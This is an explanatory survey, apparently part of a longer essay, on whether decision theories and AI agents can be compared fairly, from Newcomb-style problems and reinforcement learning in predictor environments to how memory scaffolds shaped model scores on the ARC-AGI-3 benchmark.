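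Problems that reward a particular decision theory are easy to invent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a theory that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. It usually does badly, but a predictor could reward only agents that follow it. They therefore concede that no decision theory can outperform all others in every setting. They hope that one theory might match or beat every rival in all fair problems, if someone can make "fair" precise. They report being unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory (FDT) loses, although a later proof sketch suggests that every theory loses on some apparently fair problem.

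The definition requires a test to reward agents for what they do, not for how they are built. It also allows environments that Legg and Hutter's framework leaves out. Their environments respond only to actions the agent has already taken, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to an action the agent has not yet taken.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz doubts that this definition is neutral. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff also depends on what is already in box B, which the agent cannot control. If "depends" refers to evidence instead, EDT will often outperform FDT. Schwarz thinks FDT does better only on a special reading of "fair" that suits it, and even then not in every problem.

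He also argues that the winner depends on how one measures success. A blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares illustrates this. A program will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. She always expects payment from agents who would pay, and wrongly expects it from 0.09% of those who would refuse.

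| Measure | Agents who pay | Agents who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss among those she blackmails | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among all agents | $1,000 | $900 |

Followers of CDT pay and followers of FDT refuse, so CDT does better by the first measure and FDT by the second. If the blackmailer's error rate rises above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, so followers of FDT also pay.

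Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to count how often agents end up in bad situations, as an engineer might when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose. Selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, though he accepts that he cannot prove this is the right test. In a later post, he argues that comparing wealth is relevant only if everyone faces the same choice. If a host offers followers of CDT a five-star menu and followers of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread, the quality of their dinners is no evidence for CDT.

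He also describes a case where he thinks FDT does worse by any reasonable measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, and its followers live much worse lives than followers of CDT. It is hard to say whether this problem is fair, because the man's existence depended on his father's choice, not his own, but FDT treats the two choices as outputs of the same function.

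An agent's success also depends on what it cares about. To build an agent that succeeds in our world, Schwarz would have it follow CDT and give it some concern for others. Such an agent would often cooperate where a selfish follower of CDT would not. If it also had enough pride, it would refuse to pay blackmailers.

### The 2026 causal model

Accounts of Newcomb's problem often call the predictor reliable without explaining how she makes her predictions. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows that the ranking of decision theories depends on how she makes them. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, for example through education, and compares the average payoff each theory would produce. This is close to Greene's experiment on theories, but Sjölander writes out the causal model.

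Let $x$ be the sum in box A and $z$ the possible prize in box B. If everyone follows theory $d$, the average payoff is

$$E[U(d)] = x \cdot P(\text{two-boxing}) + z \cdot \bigl(1 - P(\text{prediction of two-boxing})\bigr)$$

with both probabilities taken under theory $d$. Sjölander assumes that the agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Everyone then takes both boxes under CDT and one box under EDT. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when the population switches from EDT to CDT. CDT's lead over EDT is then $x - z\Delta$, so CDT earns more if

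$$\Delta < \frac{x}{z}$$

With the usual boxes, $x/z$ is 0.001. If the predictor would be right with probability $p$ about followers of either theory, then $\Delta = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, and the break-even point is again 50.05%.

But a predictor's past accuracy does not determine $\Delta$. Suppose one predictor looks only at people's age, sex and education. She has been right 99% of the time because people's backgrounds shape how they decide. The policy-maker then changes everyone's theory without changing their backgrounds, so the predictions stay the same. Another predictor reads neural activity that reflects the agent's theory, and remains 99% accurate after the change. If half the population has the background of a typical one-boxer, the averages are:

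| Basis of the prediction | Δ | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and education | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Neural activity | 0.98 | $11,000 | $990,000 |

Changing the amounts in the boxes can also reverse the ranking of EDT and CDT. If a predictor has been 99% accurate but relies partly on background, so that $\Delta$ is 0.5, EDT leads by $499,000 with the usual boxes. If box A instead contains $900 and the prize in box B is $1,000, CDT leads by $400.

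Sjölander also proves more generally that, for agents with accurate beliefs, CDT earns at least as much as any theory under which everyone acts alike, provided that theories affect payoffs only through the acts they recommend. The smoking lesion meets this condition, but Newcomb's problem does not when the theory also influences the prediction. A tester who uses only problems that meet the condition therefore ensures that EDT cannot beat CDT, while a tester who also includes problems with predictors makes it possible for EDT to do so.

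Sjölander does not analyse FDT, but his formula applies to any theory that has everyone make the same choice, provided that the predictor does not distinguish between theories that make the same recommendation. Followers of FDT would take one box when the prediction reflects their reasoning. They should take both when it reflects only age, sex and education, for the same reason that they smoke in the lesion problem. FDT would then match the better of its rivals in each row of the table. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's hope in these two environments, but only if the agents know how the predictor works.

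### How much weight predictors deserve

Neither CDT nor EDT does better than the other on both Newcomb's problem and Wells's coin problem, assuming that Wells's averages are right. With a 99% accurate predictor who reads the agent's reasoning, CDT averages $11,000 in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 in the coin problem, while EDT averages $990,000 in Newcomb's problem and −$1,000 in the coin problem. In a test that combines the two, EDT has the higher weighted average if Newcomb's problem has more than about 0.2% of the weight. Dividing the money in both of Newcomb's boxes by 1,000 would not change either procedure's choice, but it would raise that threshold to about 67%.

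A ranking by earnings thus depends on how predictors work, how much they offer and how often agents meet them, as well as on how the agents decide. Schwarz believes that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes realistic versions as plentiful, but its examples include medical cases like the smoking lesion, where CDT does better, and prisoner's dilemmas between people who think alike, where followers of EDT can do better by cooperating.

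## Problems built from the decision procedure being tested

Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that one decision theory might match or beat every rival on all fair problems. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) gives a recipe for turning any decision theory into a seemingly fair problem where a rival earns more. Avoiding the conclusion that no theory can fulfill this hope requires a stricter definition of "fair" or of "the same problem", and either one also affects what we can conclude from Newcomb's problem.

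### A recipe for defeating any theory

An agent can take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Beforehand, the designer works out what some decision theory, X, permits in this situation. If X permits taking the opaque box, the designer leaves it empty. Otherwise, the designer puts $2,000 in it. The agent knows all this.

Skalse assumes that X permits at least one choice, which leaves three cases. A rival theory only has to recommend the better box in each.

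| X permits | Opaque box contains | Follower of X gets | Rival takes | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 × (1 − p) on average | Transparent box | $1,000 |

Here p is the probability that the follower of X takes the opaque box. At p = 1/2, the follower averages $500. A follower who always takes the transparent box ties with the rival, but X does not require this choice. When X permits only one box, the rival earns $1,000 more.

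Suppose X is EDT and its followers know that they follow it. For them, taking the opaque box would be evidence that EDT permits it and that the box is therefore empty, so they take the $1,000. A follower of CDT can work this out and take the $2,000.

Adding an exception to X for this one problem doesn't help, because the result is a new theory and the designer can build a new problem from it. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's initial beliefs, the designer can take those into account too.

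The rival theory is just as vulnerable to a problem built from it. Suppose X and Y each recommend the transparent box in the problem built from that theory and the opaque box in the problem built from the other. Followers of either theory earn $3,000 across the two problems, so the theories tie if the problems count equally, but Y scores higher if the problem built from X counts for more.

### Why the problem seems fair

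Skalse's problem meets Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness because the payoffs depend only on the agent's act. The opaque box has the same contents for every agent, so agents who take the same box get the same amount. The designer must know what X permits, but not which theory the agent follows. The environment that punishes AIXI's first action is similar because it rewards every agent according to its actions, even though someone chose the payoffs with AIXI in mind.

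Skalse points out that two-boxers can't use their usual defence here, that they had worse options, because everyone has the same options. The designer only has to compute what decision procedure X recommends, not predict the agent, and that computation must be possible if anyone is to follow X.

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, an earlier post on the online forum LessWrong, describes two similar problems for timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. In one, a predictor simulates a follower of TDT facing the same problem, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. Box A contains $1,000. Followers of TDT know that their choice will match the simulated one, so they take only box B and get $1,000,000. Anyone else can work this out, take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

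The other problem has ten boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box that a follower of TDT is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. Followers of TDT can do no better than pick at random, which wins 10% of the time. Picking at random makes all ten boxes tie, so everyone else can work out that the money is in box 1.

Some readers objected that only followers of TDT have to consider that they might be the simulated agent. Another reader responded with a version in which a coin toss determines whether the predictor simulates a follower of TDT or of CDT. In this version, followers of TDT take one box and average $500,000, while followers of CDT take both boxes and average $501,000.

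Yet CDT leads only because its mistake costs both groups money. If CDT also recommended taking one box, everyone would get $1,000,000. So an agent can come first by making a choice that lowers its own score, as long as that choice lowers its rival's score slightly more.

### Three senses of "the same problem"

One way to resist the counterexample is to deny that followers of X and Y face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three things this could mean:

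- **Physical equivalence:** the environments have the same states and available actions, and the actions have the same consequences and value.
- **Experiential equivalence:** the agents observe the same things before they choose.
- **Epistemic equivalence:** the agents give every statement the same probability when they choose.

Followers of X and Y see the same boxes with the same contents, so their situations are physically and experientially equivalent. But if they know which theory they follow, they draw different conclusions from their own choices. A follower of X who takes the opaque box can conclude that X permits taking it and that the box is empty, but a follower of Y who takes it can't conclude either. If "the same problem" requires epistemic equivalence, the two followers have not faced the same problem, and the comparison does not show that Y outperformed X.

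This standard would also rule out some comparisons on Newcomb's problem. Agents who know they follow EDT can predict that they will take one box and infer that box B is probably full, while agents who know they follow CDT can infer that it is probably empty. Because their beliefs differ, they would not be facing the same problem, so their winnings would not be comparable. The comparison could still be valid if the agents could not predict their own choices.

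The standard would be hard to apply in a real evaluation. A tester can give every agent the same environment and instructions, but cannot easily ensure that they have the same beliefs about themselves.

One could instead say that X is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other box. But followers of Y also seem right to take the $2,000. Which choice is rational would then depend on the theory an agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

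A mathematical result suggests that such failures can come from missing knowledge. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* considers agents that use a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, and choose by searching for proofs about the consequences of their actions. On any problem where payoffs provably depend only on the action, the UDT agent does at least as well as a given rival if its axioms let it prove what the rival does and what the rival gets. However, adding axioms produces a different agent, and a designer can build another problem from the new agent.

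### Agent Simulates Predictor

Payoffs can also depend on how much computing an agent does. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent faces Newcomb's boxes but has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate her and learn what she predicted. Once it knows, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but she can reason that a powerful agent will do this, so she leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a weaker agent that could not simulate her might take only box B and get $1,000,000.

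*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with an agent and a predictor that search for mathematical proofs about each other. One uses PA, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic. The other uses ZFC, the stronger axioms of set theory, which are enough to prove that whatever PA proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that some choice gives it $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and makes the first choice for which it finds one.

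| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | Proofs in ZFC up to a maximum length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Proofs in ZFC up to a maximum length | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | $1,000 |

With ZFC, the agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it will. It can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000.

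With Peano arithmetic and unlimited time, the agent can instead work out what the predictor did. If box B is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If box B is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove this, so it leaves box B empty. One commenter notes that this agent cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be defensible.

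*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a LessWrong discussion, describes a bargaining game with a similar result, in which the better predictor ends up with less money. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither wins anything. A person who knows that the other player is an excellent predictor writes 9. The other player foresees this and writes 1, because $1 is better than nothing.

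The participants disagreed about whether Agent Simulates Predictor is fair. The objection is that the predictor can predict only agents with sufficiently simple algorithms. Suppose two agents take one box, one after a short argument and the other after a long simulation. The predictor may foresee only the first agent's choice, so the same action could earn $1,000,000 or nothing. The problem fit none of the three formal classes of fair problems that one participant had defined.

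Another participant defended the problem because it captures something about real bargaining. A third imagined a long series of these encounters, with a predictor who learns from the agent's past choices. If the agent keeps to one policy, the predictor will eventually predict its choices correctly whatever its source code, so only the policy would matter.

### Replacing fairness with weights

One participant in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* questioned the need to define fairness and suggested looking instead for a theory that "offers the best trade-offs on the actual distribution of decision problems". The reply was that studying classes of fair problems had already led to CDT and TDT, and that this theoretical work is separate from building agents that can cope with unfairness. The suggestion would also require estimating how often agents will meet each kind of problem.

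*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post from 2026, accepts that problems need weights but argues that most of the weights cancel out. It considers five problems:

| Problem | FDT gets | CDT gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Prize for using CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Prize for using FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

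In Revenge and Apology, the predictor simulates the agent and deceives the simulation into believing it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She fills box B in Revenge if the simulated agent takes both boxes, and in Apology if it takes only one. The real agent knows about the deception and takes both boxes.

If each $w$ is the weight of the problem named in its subscript, FDT's lead over CDT is

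$$999{,}000\,w_{\text{Newcomb}} + 1{,}000{,}000\,(w_{\text{Apology}} - w_{\text{Revenge}}) + 1{,}000{,}000\,(w_{\text{FDT prize}} - w_{\text{CDT prize}})$$

The post argues that mirror-image problems should have equal weights. The last two terms are then zero, and FDT wins because of Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's problem does not cancel in this way, because followers of FDT would take both boxes if the predictor rewarded that instead.

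The result depends on giving the rigged problems and their mirror images equal weight. If Newcomb's problem has 10% of the total weight, CDT leads when the problems rigged in its favour outweigh their mirror images by more than 9.99 percentage points. Symmetry is a good reason for equal weights if we know nothing about which problems are more common, but a tester who wants to match real conditions may know something. One commenter objects that Newcomb's problem is unfair under other reasonable definitions of fairness, because the predictor punishes people for picking the more useful option.

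A reply under the post shows that the mix of problems can also change what agents do. Suppose an agent could be facing a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in box A and a possible $1,000 in box B, or could be a simulation whose choice to take both boxes would earn the real agent $1 billion. An FDT agent that cares equally about both possibilities takes both boxes, but it would take only box B if the small problem were the only possibility. Its score on one problem therefore depends on which other problems it thinks it might be facing.

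### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

Agents that learn by trial and error need not start with a decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such agents learn when their rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. In the paper's example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers treat it the same every day. But if everyone knows that it always drives carefully, some will cut in front of it.

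In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability $p$ that the agent will take one box, and fills box B with that probability. The expected reward is $10p$ for taking one box and $10p + 5$ for taking both. Taking both is always better by 5 when $p$ is fixed, but the agent's average reward is

$$p \cdot 10p + (1 - p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p$$

The best policy is therefore always to take one box, which earns 10. Always taking both earns 5.

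Bell and colleagues considered agents that, like Q-learning, estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one that looks best. They proved that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and its policy settles, every action it still takes must be the best available given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the agent ends up with half of the best possible reward.

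The theorem requires accurate estimates for all actions. An agent that stops trying one action may have a wrong estimate for it, and could settle on taking one box. An agent's choice can therefore depend as much on how much it explores as on any explicit theory. Bell and colleagues also cite work on agents that assign values to whole policies. Such agents usually settle on the policy that EDT would favour, which here is taking one box.

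Some agents never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent goes to Damascus or Aleppo and earns 10 if Death is in the other city, and nothing otherwise. Death chooses between the cities with the same probabilities as the agent. Tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average, and always going to the same city earns nothing. Only the coin toss is ratifiable. One common kind of agent nearly always takes the action that looks best and otherwise explores by acting at random. It never tosses a fair coin, so it cannot settle on a policy if it keeps exploring.

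Another kind of agent, called softmax, gives better-looking actions a higher probability. In a version of the problem where going to Aleppo earns 5 even if Death is there, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which earns about 6.67 on average. In simulations with at least 20,000 runs per setting, softmax agents reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

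However, Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which softmax agents almost surely never settle. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for losing, against an opponent with the same policy as the agent, these agents kept switching between actions in ever longer cycles. The behavior a tester observes may therefore depend on when the test stops.

### Environments that simulate the agent

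Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, let an environment run a copy of the agent and base rewards on what the copy does. They add such environments to Legg and Hutter's measure and argue that an agent must reflect on its own behaviour to do well across many of them.

They prove that two agents can then get different scores even if their behavior would be identical in every ordinary environment. Suppose one agent always goes left. A second agent does the same, except that it would go right if it had just gone right on its first move and received no reward. This never happens, because its first move is always left. An environment can still simulate each agent in that situation and give it a reward of 1 if it would go left. The first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0. The usual definition of fairness lets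 payoffs depend on what an agent would do, so it seems to allow this environment, although nothing either agent actually does could explain the difference.

Alexander and colleagues also tested standard learning agents. In their Tempting Button environment, a button appears on a quarter of turns, and the agent earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. On the other turns, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button. The agent loses 1 if it would push and earns 1 if it would not. If an agent pushes with probability $r$, its average reward is

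$$0.25(2r - 1) + 0.75(1 - 2r) = 0.5 - r$$

Never pushing therefore earns 0.5 per turn, while always pushing loses 0.5. The researchers ran each agent for 100,000 steps and repeated the test five times:

| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| PPO | −0.242 |
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |

All four agents did worse than an agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to push, which would average zero. Pushing the button always brings an immediate reward, and the agents can't tell from what they observe that their losses on other turns come from their willingness to push.

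A small modification to the agent can help in some of these environments. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken all the actions in its history. If not, it repeats its first action from then on. The check never fails outside a simulation, so the modification cannot change the agent's score in any ordinary environment. But it makes the simulated copy's behaviour simple and predictable, which makes the rewards easier to learn.

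The researchers tested this on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with added penalties that depended on a simulation. In one version, agents avoided the penalty by acting as they would have if all their past rewards had been zero. In the other, they avoided it by acting as if they learned at half their actual speed. DQN and PPO both performed significantly better with the modification in each version. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that other environments could penalize the modified agents, so whether the modification raises an agent's overall score depends on the reference machine.

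These tests also restrict which agents can take part. The environment must be able to create copies of the agent and train them separately, and copies with the same training must act alike. If an agent's copies all write to the same file, for example, running a simulation could change the behaviour of the agent being tested.

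## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scaffolds, two scores

People cannot take a test that runs copies of the agent. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed ARC-AGI-3 so that people and AI models could take the same test. It was released in March 2026 and consists of small video games without instructions. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for one model on the same set of games, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. Which score is fairer depends partly on whether an agent's memory counts as part of the agent or part of the test.

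### Intelligence within a human scope

The ideas behind the benchmark come from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize. Chollet argued that intelligence is always relative to a scope, meaning a set of tasks and the value someone places on each. He concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that a learner must make assumptions about its problems, and he thought human assumptions suit a narrow range of them. Human intelligence is general in the way physical fitness is. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but cannot survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

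Legg and Hutter wanted a measure "in no way anthropocentric". Chollet considers a human frame of reference necessary, because human tasks are the only scope we can currently assess meaningfully. He accepts that valuing one scope over another is "entirely subjective", the same words Leike and Hutter used to criticise the universal measure. The designer still has to choose the weights, but Chollet asks them to state the choice openly.

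Within a given scope of tasks, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Skill alone is a poor guide because developers can raise it by adding training data. With unlimited data, a program that only looks up the most similar stored situation could play any video game well. A fair comparison therefore requires systems that start with similar knowledge and can learn the same tasks to the same standard. The system that needs less experience to do so is more intelligent.

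To compare machines with people, Chollet proposed tasks that assume only "core knowledge", the assumptions that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. For example, people expect objects to persist and to move as wholes, and other agents to pursue goals. The tasks should not require language or learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet acknowledges that this is not neutral towards every possible architecture, since a system that lacks these assumptions is at a disadvantage and one with more built-in knowledge should not take the test.

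### How the games work

Each game in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include pressing up to five different keys, undoing a move and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves, and later levels combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go".

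ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for a competition. All games in a set count equally, so near-copies would distort the total. To avoid near-copies, the designers asked whether one program could solve both games in a pair and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar.

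Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them completed. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this rule, not that the average player can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. momom2, a forum commenter, objects that the selection and the scoring together guarantee high scores for humans. The rule does exclude games that people find too hard, even those that some AI system might find easy. This is consistent with Chollet's human scope, but it means the benchmark cannot show whether people or machines learn better in general.

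### Scoring by the number of actions

Suppose a typical player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI finishes it in $a$ actions. The AI's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. If $h$ is 10, an AI that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. An AI that takes 8 actions reaches the cap of 115%. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions.

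Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first has 1/15 of the weight and the fifth has 5/15. The score cannot exceed the total weight of the levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first three gets at most 6/15, or 40%.

The squaring can decide which agent ranks first. Suppose agent F finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do, while agent G takes as many actions as people do on the first three levels and then gets stuck.

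| Scoring rule | F | G | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels completed, weighted | 100% | 40% | F |
| $h/a$, not squared | 50% | 40% | F |
| $h/a$, squared | 25% | 40% | G |

ARC Prize chose the square because it considered half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions. A tester who cared more about finishing the game could reasonably prefer one of the other rules.

The human baseline, $h$, is another choice. At first, it was the number of actions the second-best player took on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player's count, so that one unusually efficient run would no longer set the standard. If the second-best player takes 10 actions and the median player takes 14, the switch raises the score of an AI that takes 20 from 25% to 49%.

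Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning or tool calls, so an agent can simulate a hundred possible moves before it makes one. At its highest reasoning effort, and with the more generous scaffold, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Whether Astra ranks above people therefore depends on whether the test counts actions or money.

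### Scores from March to November

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for Anthropic's model two weeks later. OpenAI then published its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version behind the July score. The scores come from different scaffolds and different games:

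| Date in 2026 | Model | Scaffold | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.16% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
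| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Several published comparisons mixed these conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the first score is from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones. OpenAI's scaffold raised the public score by 25 points, to 2.9 times what it was without the scaffold. Multiplying GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score by 2.9 would put it at about 22%, behind Opus 5, while adding 25 points would put it at about 33%, ahead of Opus 5.

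ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set of games is harder. The launch paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, while the testing policy states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

The widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% in the September results is another mismatched comparison. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, it compares GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard scaffold with Astra on the provider's. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump.

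By late November, the three leading companies' best scores on ARC Prize's list were 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list does not give the scaffold for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches that model's run with the provider's scaffold, so the newest scores may not be comparable with those from July. Other recent models scored far lower, including xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%. The benchmark can still separate weak models from strong ones, but the top scores are so close to 100% that it can barely rank the leaders.

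### What each scaffold remembers

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten the game Pokémon FireRed, did so badly on simple puzzles. OpenAI's models reason in private messages before they reply, and the researchers traced much of the problem to the official scaffold deleting these messages after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them, but not the plans behind those moves.

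The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than 42 frames fit within that limit. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes about 50 actions. The scaffold could therefore delete the start of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. One keeps the private reasoning. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move.

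ARC Prize now uses two scaffolds. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The "Provider Adapter" uses the memory features that a model's own developer has designed, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort:

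| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Adapter's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Each run cost between about $17,000 and $23,000 with the adapter, and between about $26,000 and $50,000 with the standard scaffold. Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting with the standard scaffold, and the run cost less.

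The same interface can affect models differently. When the scaffold deletes private reasoning, a model that writes its whole plan in its visible reply loses little, but a model trained to think privately and answer briefly may lose most of what it has learned about the game. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records that the original instructions told models their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, and that ARC Prize later reworded them to invite models to carry context forward. How much a model benefits from this invitation still depends on how well it takes notes.

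Astra's own results hint at such an effect. On the standard scaffold, it scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, but with the adapter it scored slightly higher with low effort. This may be because Astra put more of its thinking into visible notes when it could not reason privately, and the standard scaffold kept those notes. ARC Prize does not explain the result, and it bases each score on a single run.

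The adapter's advantage ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Some of that variation is inevitable, because every setting scored close to 100% with the adapter, so those with the lowest standard scores had the most room to improve. Showing that the choice of scaffold can reverse the order of competing models would require testing at least two models with both scaffolds, and the Astra report covers only one.

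### Scaffolds built for the games

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One scaffold, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search its record of past moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with this scaffold and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% either way.

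ARC Prize concluded that the model could evidently read the grid and use the controls, which follows from its 97.1% score on one game. It also concluded that a specially engineered scaffold is a poor measure of progress, because success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to new ones. The example gives weaker support to this second conclusion, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. The scaffold carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another.

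Later scaffolds came close to a perfect score on the public games. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% across all 25 with a scaffold that keeps the game's history in a separate log and retrieves only the relevant parts. Its developers mention two more specialised scaffolds, WorldModeler and Schema, with similar scores. *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026) reports 100% for an agent powered by GPT-5.6 in a system where agents learn from earlier runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 96.4% in the same system using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. An agent with a manual is no longer new to the game, so by Chollet's definition its score is weak evidence of how efficiently it learns.

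Near-perfect scores on the public games are also weak evidence that a scaffold would work elsewhere. ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize leaves public scores off its official leaderboard, but its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists them, and they vary widely. DreamTeam scored 38.1% using six agents with fixed roles that share files and a model of the game. An adapted version of the general-purpose scaffold OpenClaw scored 5.2%.

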